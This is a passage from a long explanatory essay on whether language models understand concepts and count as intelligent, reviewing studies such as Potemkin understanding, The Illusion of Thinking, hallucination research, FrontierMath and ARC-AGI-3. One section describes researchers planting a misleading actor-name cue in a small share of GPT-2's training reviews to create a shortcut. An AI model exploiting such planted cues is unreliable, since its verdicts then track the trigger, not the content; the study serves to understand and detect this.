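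A model may also use separate circuitry to explain a concept and to apply it, so the definition ties understanding to a particular task. Other researchers use the term "Potemkin understanding", meaning a façade, when a model explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that such a model may still have the right circuitry, since the failure alone doesn't show whether that circuitry was absent or overridden.

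The risk of that reply is that no evidence would ever count against a model, because every failure could be a failure of recruitment and every missing circuit could have an undiscovered substitute. The taxi research suggests that the definition can avoid this. The versions trained on shortest routes did poorly on several independent measures of an internal map, and anyone who insists that they had one anyway would need to say where it was. The burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that the circuitry exists.

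### Small models, partial reconstructions and the word itself

Most of the clearest results come from models much smaller than the leading ones, or from networks trained for a single task. Larger models have more room to memorise and nobody can trace them in full, so these results may not carry over to them. Queloz and Beckmann answer that results from small models prove what transformers can learn, and that larger models seem if anything to generalise better. They suggest that training has more ways out of a poor solution in a larger network, that simple solutions take up a greater share of the network's possible settings, and that spare capacity lets it learn rare tasks that a small network neglects. These are reasons to expect sound circuitry in large models, but Queloz and Beckmann accept that showing a particular model used it for a particular answer needs separate evidence.

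The reconstructions are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, which they call a biased sample, and even those capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. Their imitation network leaves gaps, which they fill with error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so a graph cannot show why the model moved information from one word to another.

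Interventions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Lindsey and colleagues note that some of their checks on internal features were bound to agree with the graph because of how they ran the experiment, and they give most weight to changes in what Claude writes. The switches from asking about vision to asking about appetite and from Austin to Sacramento are both changes of that kind, so they remain fairly strong evidence. The handwritten labels are less reliable. The researchers fixed them before running the interventions, so they couldn't adjust a label to suit the result, but they also say that the labels miss considerable detail.

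Even with a perfect reconstruction, someone could still deny that any of this is understanding. A pocket calculator has sound circuitry for addition, pressing the keys activates it correctly, and it controls the display, yet few people would say the calculator understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that their definition is for AI models, or that the calculator has a very narrow understanding that nothing else in it builds on. Unlike the calculator's circuitry, Llama's adder is used for several subjects and takes its inputs from ordinary sentences. Someone who ties understanding to a cluster of abilities would also expect the system to notice a wrong sum and say why it is wrong, using the same grasp of addition for both. Claude has separate machinery for adding and for explaining addition, which counts against it by that standard.

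Doubts about grounding also remain. The taxi model's internal map fits Manhattan, but it would fit a board game equally well if the squares connected in the same way. Queloz and Beckmann's definition allows for this by requiring an "independently warranted interpretation" of the internal states. Experiments can show that a state behaves as a marker for a particular intersection, but whether it is about a place in New York depends on what else connects the model's tokens to the city. Settling that requires a theory of meaning, and philosophers already disagree about which one is right.

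## What do the models' successes and failures show?

Nobody can fully trace how a leading model produces its output, so judgements about what it understands rest mostly on its behaviour. A doctor who wants to know whether a model understands Addison's disease will ask it questions and see how many it gets right. She will probably conclude that it understands the disease if it does well and that it doesn't if it does badly. Both inferences work tolerably for medical students, but they are less reliable for language models, which can have one ability while lacking another that a student would usually have too.

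### Explaining a rule and applying it

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams still work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

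They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant string x, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A minimal set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F_h,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S  ⟹  f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore has the concept. But this inference holds only for interpretations in F_h. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way no person would, answer the same questions correctly, and still make mistakes elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

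In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete such a poem, whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept. The models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example under given constraints, and 40% of the time when asked to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. When asked to judge whether an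 example fit, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55, on a scale where 1 is equivalent to random guessing.

A model might do this badly because its idea of the concept is consistent but mistaken. To test for that, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so in fewer than 2%. Such contradictions are therefore not inevitable in a language model. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a broader automated test in which models wrote, answered and marked their own follow-up questions.

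The study's main weakness is that it has no measured human score. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but plenty of economics students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and miss one in a table. They partly address this worry with a harder initial test, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples, whereas a tutor would expect much more from a student who had passed the same test.

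In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann dispute the word "Potemkin" because a fake village front has nothing behind it, whereas GPT-4o could state the rhyme scheme and spot the error. On their reading, part of the competence was present but did not control what the model wrote. If GPT-4o had no grasp of rhyme, asking it to check its own lines would not have helped. It caught the fault when asked, which favours Queloz and Beckmann in this case. Their reading has less support where a model misclassifies an example, because that is a failure of recognition.

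### Writing a passage and answering questions about it

People who can write an expert summary can nearly always recognise one. In an early direct test of whether models understand what they generate, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues proposed that models lack this link because training rewards them for reproducing expert text and encourages understanding only where that helps. Let g be how well someone performs a task t by producing an answer, and u how well they do on a test of understanding for the same task. The hypothesis is

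g(human, t) = g(model, t)  ⟹  u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In words, a person who wrote as well as the model would understand noticeably more. This does not imply that models write better than they read, only that their reading lags behind what their writing would lead one to expect of a person.

The first test compared producing an answer with choosing the right one from a list, across 13 datasets of dialogue, reading, summarising and everyday reasoning. On ten of them, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at producing answers but did worse than them at choosing. The gap in choosing widened when the options were harder to tell apart. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed consistently accurate.

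In the second test, the models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People who read the models' text answered these questions more accurately than the models did.

The comparison in the first test is slightly uneven. A writer can avoid whatever she finds difficult, and many different summaries will satisfy a judge, but a multiple-choice question has one right answer and the tester chooses the misleading options. This is true for people as well, which is why West and colleagues needed the human scores. In the second test, they assumed without measuring it that people answer questions about their own writing with near-perfect accuracy, which is plausible for a short story.

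Later studies found related inconsistencies. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes GPT-4 answering a question correctly and then marking the same answer wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that several models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing one. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared the scores a model gives a set of candidate answers when answering with those it gives when checking. They found a large gap and narrowed it by 31.8% on average with extra training, so at least part of it comes from how developers train the models.

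Language models can check simple facts more easily than they can supply them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease." The models learned to confirm the cure before they could name it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure before they lost the ability to confirm it.

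The researchers then replaced the cure with a different one in the training text. The models gave the new cure when asked for it, but when asked whether each cure was right, they said yes to both the old and the new. Suppose a guideline halves the recommended dose of a drug. A doctor who asks a model for the dose might get the new figure, while a colleague who asks whether the old dose is correct might be told that it is. Texts that announce a new fact seldom say which old one it replaces, so Davidson and colleagues think this failure is likely in practice.

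They also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both state and confirm recent facts that many people had written about. They could often confirm less familiar facts that they could not state, but could do neither with the most obscure ones. *UQ* (2025), which tested models on questions nobody had yet answered, likewise found that models' ability to check answers was growing faster than their ability to produce them.

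These results are compatible with the earlier ones because West and colleagues compared models with people, while Davidson and colleagues compared each model with itself. Confirming a single fact is also much easier than telling a good summary from one that is subtly wrong. But these results do rule out the general claim that models write better than they understand, since the reverse is true on some tasks.

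### Puzzles that get longer

Apple researchers set off the loudest dispute of this kind in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

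2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.

On the smallest puzzles, models that answered without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write much more. Even when given the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

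Alex Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original study had marked models as failing on puzzles that can't be solved. He was right, and Shojaee and colleagues later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. But the objection doesn't explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing with three pairs. That version can be solved in 11 moves, and the model went wrong after about four.

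Lawsen also objected that the Tower of Hanoi tests the ability to write very long lists. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it writes a faultless list of T tokens with probability

pᵀ

Writing out one move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so the solution for eight discs takes about 2,550. A model that makes an average of one error per 10,000 tokens would complete it correctly 77% of the time, and one that averages an error per 1,000 tokens only 8% of the time, even if both use the correct method. The models' output limits matter less, because Lawsen calculates that they would prevent a full solution only from 12 or 13 discs, and he concedes that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. He suggests that the models cut their answers short, citing one that wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long.

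In his own test, he asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This is weak evidence that the models can solve problems, since the program appears in many textbooks, but it shows that models could have the rule available and still fail to list the moves. Giving them the procedure didn't help, which supports the same conclusion, because a model that already has the rule gains little from being told it.

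The experiment therefore showed that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text, but it did not establish that they lacked the idea behind the procedure. Lawsen's objections do not explain why the models failed on short River Crossing puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of that puzzle. If so, the models' skill at the Tower of Hanoi came partly from familiarity with it.

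### When a failure has another cause

Psychologists separate performance, or how well someone does on a task, from competence, the capacity to do it under ideal conditions. A student may fail an exam on material she knows because she is nervous, or pass one on material she doesn't know by cheating. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that researchers apply this distinction to models' successes but not to their failures, which they take to show a lack of competence.

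Sometimes a model fails a test because the test also requires a skill it wasn't meant to measure. To test grammar, researchers can ask a model to reply with the number of the better sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Hu and Frank found in 2024 that the second method often gives better results, so some models that fail the quiz do track the grammar. In another case, people outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

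A model can also fail because it runs out of computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose. It was given a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars "because the ___ were too big". Its answer changed from "jars" after a few rounds to "glow sticks" after more, though its weights stayed the same. Interference is another possible cause of failure, as when memorised answers hid the rotation circuit in the modular addition network.

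It is hard to decide which of a test's demands are incidental to the skill being tested. Models do worse on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models cannot reason by analogy in general. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a program to help them. Whether counting is part of the skill depends on what we mean by analogy. Writing out 255 moves without a slip seems incidental to understanding the Tower of Hanoi, but noticing that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out" is closely tied to understanding rhyme.

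This kind of excuse is worth accepting when someone can identify a change that removes the obstacle and show that the model then succeeds. Most of Millière and Rathkopf's examples pass this test. The test also prevents people from excusing every failure this way.

They describe a second bias, dismissing a model's method because people would do it differently. Claude's two-path method for 36 + 59 is unlike the one children learn at school, but it should be judged by how well it works on other sums. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that critics may compare models with an idealised picture of people, for example by expecting near-perfect grammar from a network while overlooking the mistakes that people make.

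### When a success has another cause

To see how a model would use a misleading cue, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They altered about 0.3% of the training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. On reviews with their original names, the model correctly classified 84% of the positive ones and 70% of the negative ones. When the researchers inserted the name linked to the opposite label, accuracy fell to 54% on positive reviews and 33% on negative ones.

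When the name suggested the correct verdict, they rose to 97% and 87%. Test reviews containing the same cue would therefore have made the model look better at judging reviews than it was. A few attention heads in the later layers responded to the name and pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review. The experiment shows that shortcuts are easy to create, but not how common they are, because the researchers planted this one and GPT-2 is a small, old model.

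Researchers can look for shortcuts they did not plant by testing the steps that an answer should depend on. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) did this for questions about how objects in a scene will move. Most of the models' correct answers came when they passed only three or four of the five supporting tests. If they had worked out their answers from the scene, they should have been right mostly when they passed all five. This suggests that they often reached the answer in some other way, though badly designed supporting tests could also explain the result.

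A model may also have seen a benchmark's questions in training, because developers gather training text from the web, where the questions and their solutions often end up. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software problems, in February 2026. The Decoder summarised the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and recalling them would have raised their scores. But OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tests would have lowered scores, and nobody could tell from a model's score which effect was larger.

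### Invented facts

Models often state falsehoods fluently and confidently, and citations they invented have been submitted to courts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

Kalai and colleagues prove that ordinary training would lead to such errors even if the training text contained none. A model that has seen enough sums can learn the rule for addition and use it to work out new sums, but no rule would let it work out the title of a computer scientist's thesis from his name. If it hasn't memorised the title, it can still produce a plausible one because it has learned what thesis titles look like.

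Kalai and colleagues also blame the way people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance p of being right then gains by guessing. If a wrong answer cost c points, the expected score for answering would be

p − (1 − p)c

and guessing would pay only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A doctor asking about a dose would want a penalty far higher than that, and a model that developers have tuned to do well on tests without one has learned the wrong policy for her. On this explanation, inventing an answer need not reveal any misunderstanding of the subject.

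The mathematics has limited bearing on whether a model's statements are true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

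The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater think "hallucination" is the wrong word because it suggests that the model usually perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), they borrow Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth to hide it. They call the model's output bullshit at least in a "soft" sense, which requires no intention to deceive. The same process, designed to produce text that sounds right, generates both its true and its false sentences.

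Indifference to truth describes a base model fairly well, since the training objective rewards likely text whether or not it is true. It fits less well once developers train the model to give answers that pass checks or that raters judge correct. Davidson and colleagues found that models can often confirm a fact that they cannot state. The network therefore carries some information about which answer is true, and the dispute is then about how far that information controls what the model writes. Even a system that is indifferent to truth can be reliable. People trust a thermometer, for example, because its readings depend on the temperature.

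Newer models still invent things. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared scenes that a 2025 model wrote for a computer-generated autobiography with the documented record of the person's life. When the researchers gave the same inputs to two 2026 models, one of them GPT-5.4, the new scenes failed verification on all 60 sampled days, just as the old ones had. The test is narrow, because the inputs were a template, some example days and a quotation for the day. With so little information, a model could write a vivid scene only by making up the details, though a careful ghostwriter would have asked what happened.

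### What the 2026 models can and cannot do

The seven models in the Potemkin study, the GPT-4 tested in the Generative AI Paradox and the reasoning models that failed Apple's puzzles are all at least a generation old, so their failure rates should not be taken as those of current systems. Models have since become much better at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. According to QbitAI's September 2026 report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best model solved about 5% of its hardest level, Tier 4, when Epoch launched that level in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now scored 97.6%. It later solved the one problem that no model had solved.

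The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, which suggests that some earlier failures were due to errors in the test. But the corrections cannot account for most of the rise from 5% to nearly 100%, which is strong evidence that such models can solve more than textbook-style problems. However, the benchmark checks only final answers, so a high score doesn't show how well a model understands the reasoning behind them.

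Other weaknesses have outlasted this progress. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini observations from imaginary worlds and asked them to work out the laws. In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity,

F = mv

where in ours it equals mass times acceleration. Only six of 15 trials succeeded: three of five for Claude, two for GPT-5.5 and one for Gemini. In four of its five trials, Gemini returned to the familiar F = ma although the observations implied the other law. This looks like interference from something it had learned too well, and a doctor would have reason to worry about the same error in a patient whose illness resembles a common one.

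GPT-5.5 had the right rules in all five trials, but it failed differently in three of them, by writing the rules out as a redundant, disorganised list. That would count against it if understanding is compression, but it might pass all five trials if understanding is the ability to get new cases right.

Models also struggle to use information about someone else's beliefs. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test built from failures in groups of cooperating models, cites experiments in simulated households. Leading models in these experiments could report what a partner believed but scored 0% on the hardest tasks that required acting on it. This resembles GPT-4o's trouble with rhyme. It could also reflect poor planning, and *ToMAS* does not attribute every breakdown in cooperation to a failure to model the partner.

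Models make similar mistakes in conversations with people. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compared models' guesses about what users were thinking with the users' actual thoughts. One user, who was pleased with a reply, mentioned having no microwave, and GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was dissatisfied. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook another user's frustration at an overlong reply for approval. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate how models fail, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often models fail. Van Duijn and colleagues also caution that, in tests of this kind, a model may give the right continuation a high probability and still fail to answer in the format the tester wants.

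## Should these systems be called intelligent?

GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, while other leading models of 2026 still revert to F = ma when solving problems set in imaginary worlds where a different law holds. Whether systems with such a mixed record should be called intelligent depends on what the word means, which psychologists have never settled even for people. Two definitions written with machines in mind lead to quite different conclusions about a system trained on trillions of words.

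### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected expert definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment is whatever responds to the actions, such as a maze or a game of chess. The intelligence of an agent π is

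Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no such short description. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

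The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. A program that earns the full reward in one 20-bit environment and nothing anywhere else scores 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. An agent that earns half the reward in a single 10-bit environment scores 2⁻¹¹, 512 times as much. So Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it.

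On this definition, it doesn't matter how much data a language model needed to become good at something. Legg and Hutter accept that consequence. Critics have imagined a machine that passes every test by looking up the answers in an impossibly large table, and Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how it works if it can solve a huge range of problems. They treat Searle's Chinese room the same way. If understanding makes no difference to performance, it has no practical importance for them, and if it does make a difference, their measure already partly captures it.

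However, the formula favours a well-read model less than one might expect, because it gives the most weight to very simple environments. One such environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous action. An agent can do well there by noticing the pattern after a few turns, and knowing a lot of medicine doesn't help.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. Because a hospital ward is an extremely complex environment, success there would add almost nothing to the score. Different weights could reverse the ranking of two systems.

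### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thinks that performance alone does not measure intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

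His main argument is that developers can make a program more skilled just by giving it more data. He imagines a program that stores situations with the right responses, and handles each new situation by using the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples it could master any video game, yet it would be no better at generalising than when it began. His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

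Chollet sees a confusion in the common complaint that people move the goalposts when they stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could also have applied to many other things. A chess program may have reached the same skill by a method that works for nothing else. Mancoridis and colleagues made a similar point about exams.

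Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a language model's passing score on a medical exam is only weak evidence of intelligence if the model trained on more textbooks than any doctor could read. Testers need to give it tasks its training did not cover, and they also have to decide what counts as the learner. In Chollet's formal scheme, a training procedure for games is the "intelligent system", and the network it produces is a "skill program", a fixed record of what the system has learned. If we describe language models that way, training them is a very inefficient way to acquire skills. But a finished model can also pick up a new rule from its prompt. If we treat the finished model as the learner and its training as prior knowledge, the same model may be a fast learner. People who disagree about how efficiently models learn may only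 disagree about whether to count training as learning or as prior knowledge.

Chollet also rejects a single scale of intelligence for every possible agent, because human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest route. He therefore wants to compare AI with people, on tasks that people can do and that assume only the knowledge people are born with. He offers his definition as useful for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

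### What ARC-AGI has measured

Chollet built a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reports that models without extended reasoning still do poorly on these puzzles. It attributes the breakthrough on them to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering.

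The foundation came to believe that later models scored well on ARC-AGI-1 and its successor partly because developers had trained them on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched green to 3 and magenta to 6. ARC puzzles use the same numbers for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

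In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what each control does, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level on first meeting it and the AI needs a, the AI scores

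(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count for nothing. Reasoning between moves is free, so the test measures efficiency only in the sense of how much experience of the game the player needs.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, so the 100% figure does not mean that any one person could finish them all.

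Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a set-up that uses features OpenAI designed. There, the model's hidden reasoning carries over between requests, and software condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard set-up. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

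Both scores are informative. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the standard set-up gives a model a handicap that the human players did not have. If the model succeeds once the handicap is removed, that is good evidence that it already had the ability. But outside help can also make a model look more capable than it is. In the foundation's early trials, software that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's features differ because they manage long conversations in general and contain no strategy for the games.

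In the second set-up, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even a system that could finish the games to need much more exploration than people do, but it reports that this did not happen. It also found that Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, in which a single line might record the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced.

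Astra looks less efficient by other measures. The standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. Chollet's definition also counts training as experience, in addition to actions taken in the game, and outsiders cannot see how many similar games a developer's training included. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which reduces the benefit of practice but does not eliminate it. The results are therefore strong evidence that Astra can master unfamiliar games of this kind in few moves, but much weaker evidence that it learns from as little total experience as a person does.

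Many people call the goal of such tests artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after seeing the result. Unlike a patient's illness, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

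### The standard applied to people

A month before ARC-AGI-3 appeared, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature commentary that existing models already had general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Erika Johnson sets out their reasoning in an article for the university. They define general intelligence as ability in many domains and strong performance within them. They exclude requirements that no individual person meets, such as never making mistakes or mastering every subject. They also see no reason why intelligence must work as it does in humans.

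The remaining evidence falls into three levels, like the evidence we use to judge people. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The second level includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two levels and that this is enough to call them intelligent. They respond to the complaint that models invent facts by saying that people have false memories and we still call people intelligent.

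This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection from a machine, but its weak point is applying the same standard to machines and people. We accept conversation and exam results as evidence about people because we know roughly how people acquire such skills. Chollet argues that the same results mean less when a system acquired the skills differently. Chen and his colleagues can reply that if intelligence is breadth and depth of ability, its origin is irrelevant, but then the conclusion depends heavily on the definition. Weeks after they published, the leading models scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could finish. By Chollet's standard, the commentary was premature when it appeared, though Astra has since brought it closer to the truth.

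The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the commentary for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", although it objects more to the question than to the argument. The slip matters because people use "AGI" for very different thresholds. ARC Prize, for example, uses it to mean a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person can. Someone could accept that a model has broad and deep abilities and still deny that it meets this threshold.

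In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the commentary's evidence is circular. Engineers build language models to produce the outward signs of thought, he says, so those signs cannot show that the models think. In his example, a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but concluding that it does know the law requires a further inference. He makes an exception for code, which either runs or doesn't, because behaving as if one can program is hard to distinguish from programming.

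The circularity objection holds for the lowest standard, passing as human in conversation. Developers train models on human text and reward the answers that people like, so it is no surprise that judges mistake the results for human conversation. The objection is much weaker for a mathematical problem with a checkable answer, or for a game whose rules the model has to discover. A level of ARC-AGI-3 is like Salvaggio's example of code, because a player cannot finish it just by appearing to. Salvaggio would probably still refuse to call Astra intelligent, since he describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, and under that definition no test of behaviour could change his mind.

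In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that the comparison between people and models is unequal. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but we know that models work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. He argues that this mechanism already explains what models do, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain.

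No computer could meet this requirement, because everything a program does follows from how the program works. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but his test would rule it out for anything that engineers build and understand. The same reasoning would seem to imply that people aren't intelligent either if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. He could answer that we get the concept of intelligence from people, so they count as intelligent whatever the explanation turns out to be. But then people would qualify because they are human, and it would no longer matter whether the mechanism is known. "Token prediction" is also too coarse a description to explain much, as the modular addition experiments showed.

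### Claims about missing abilities

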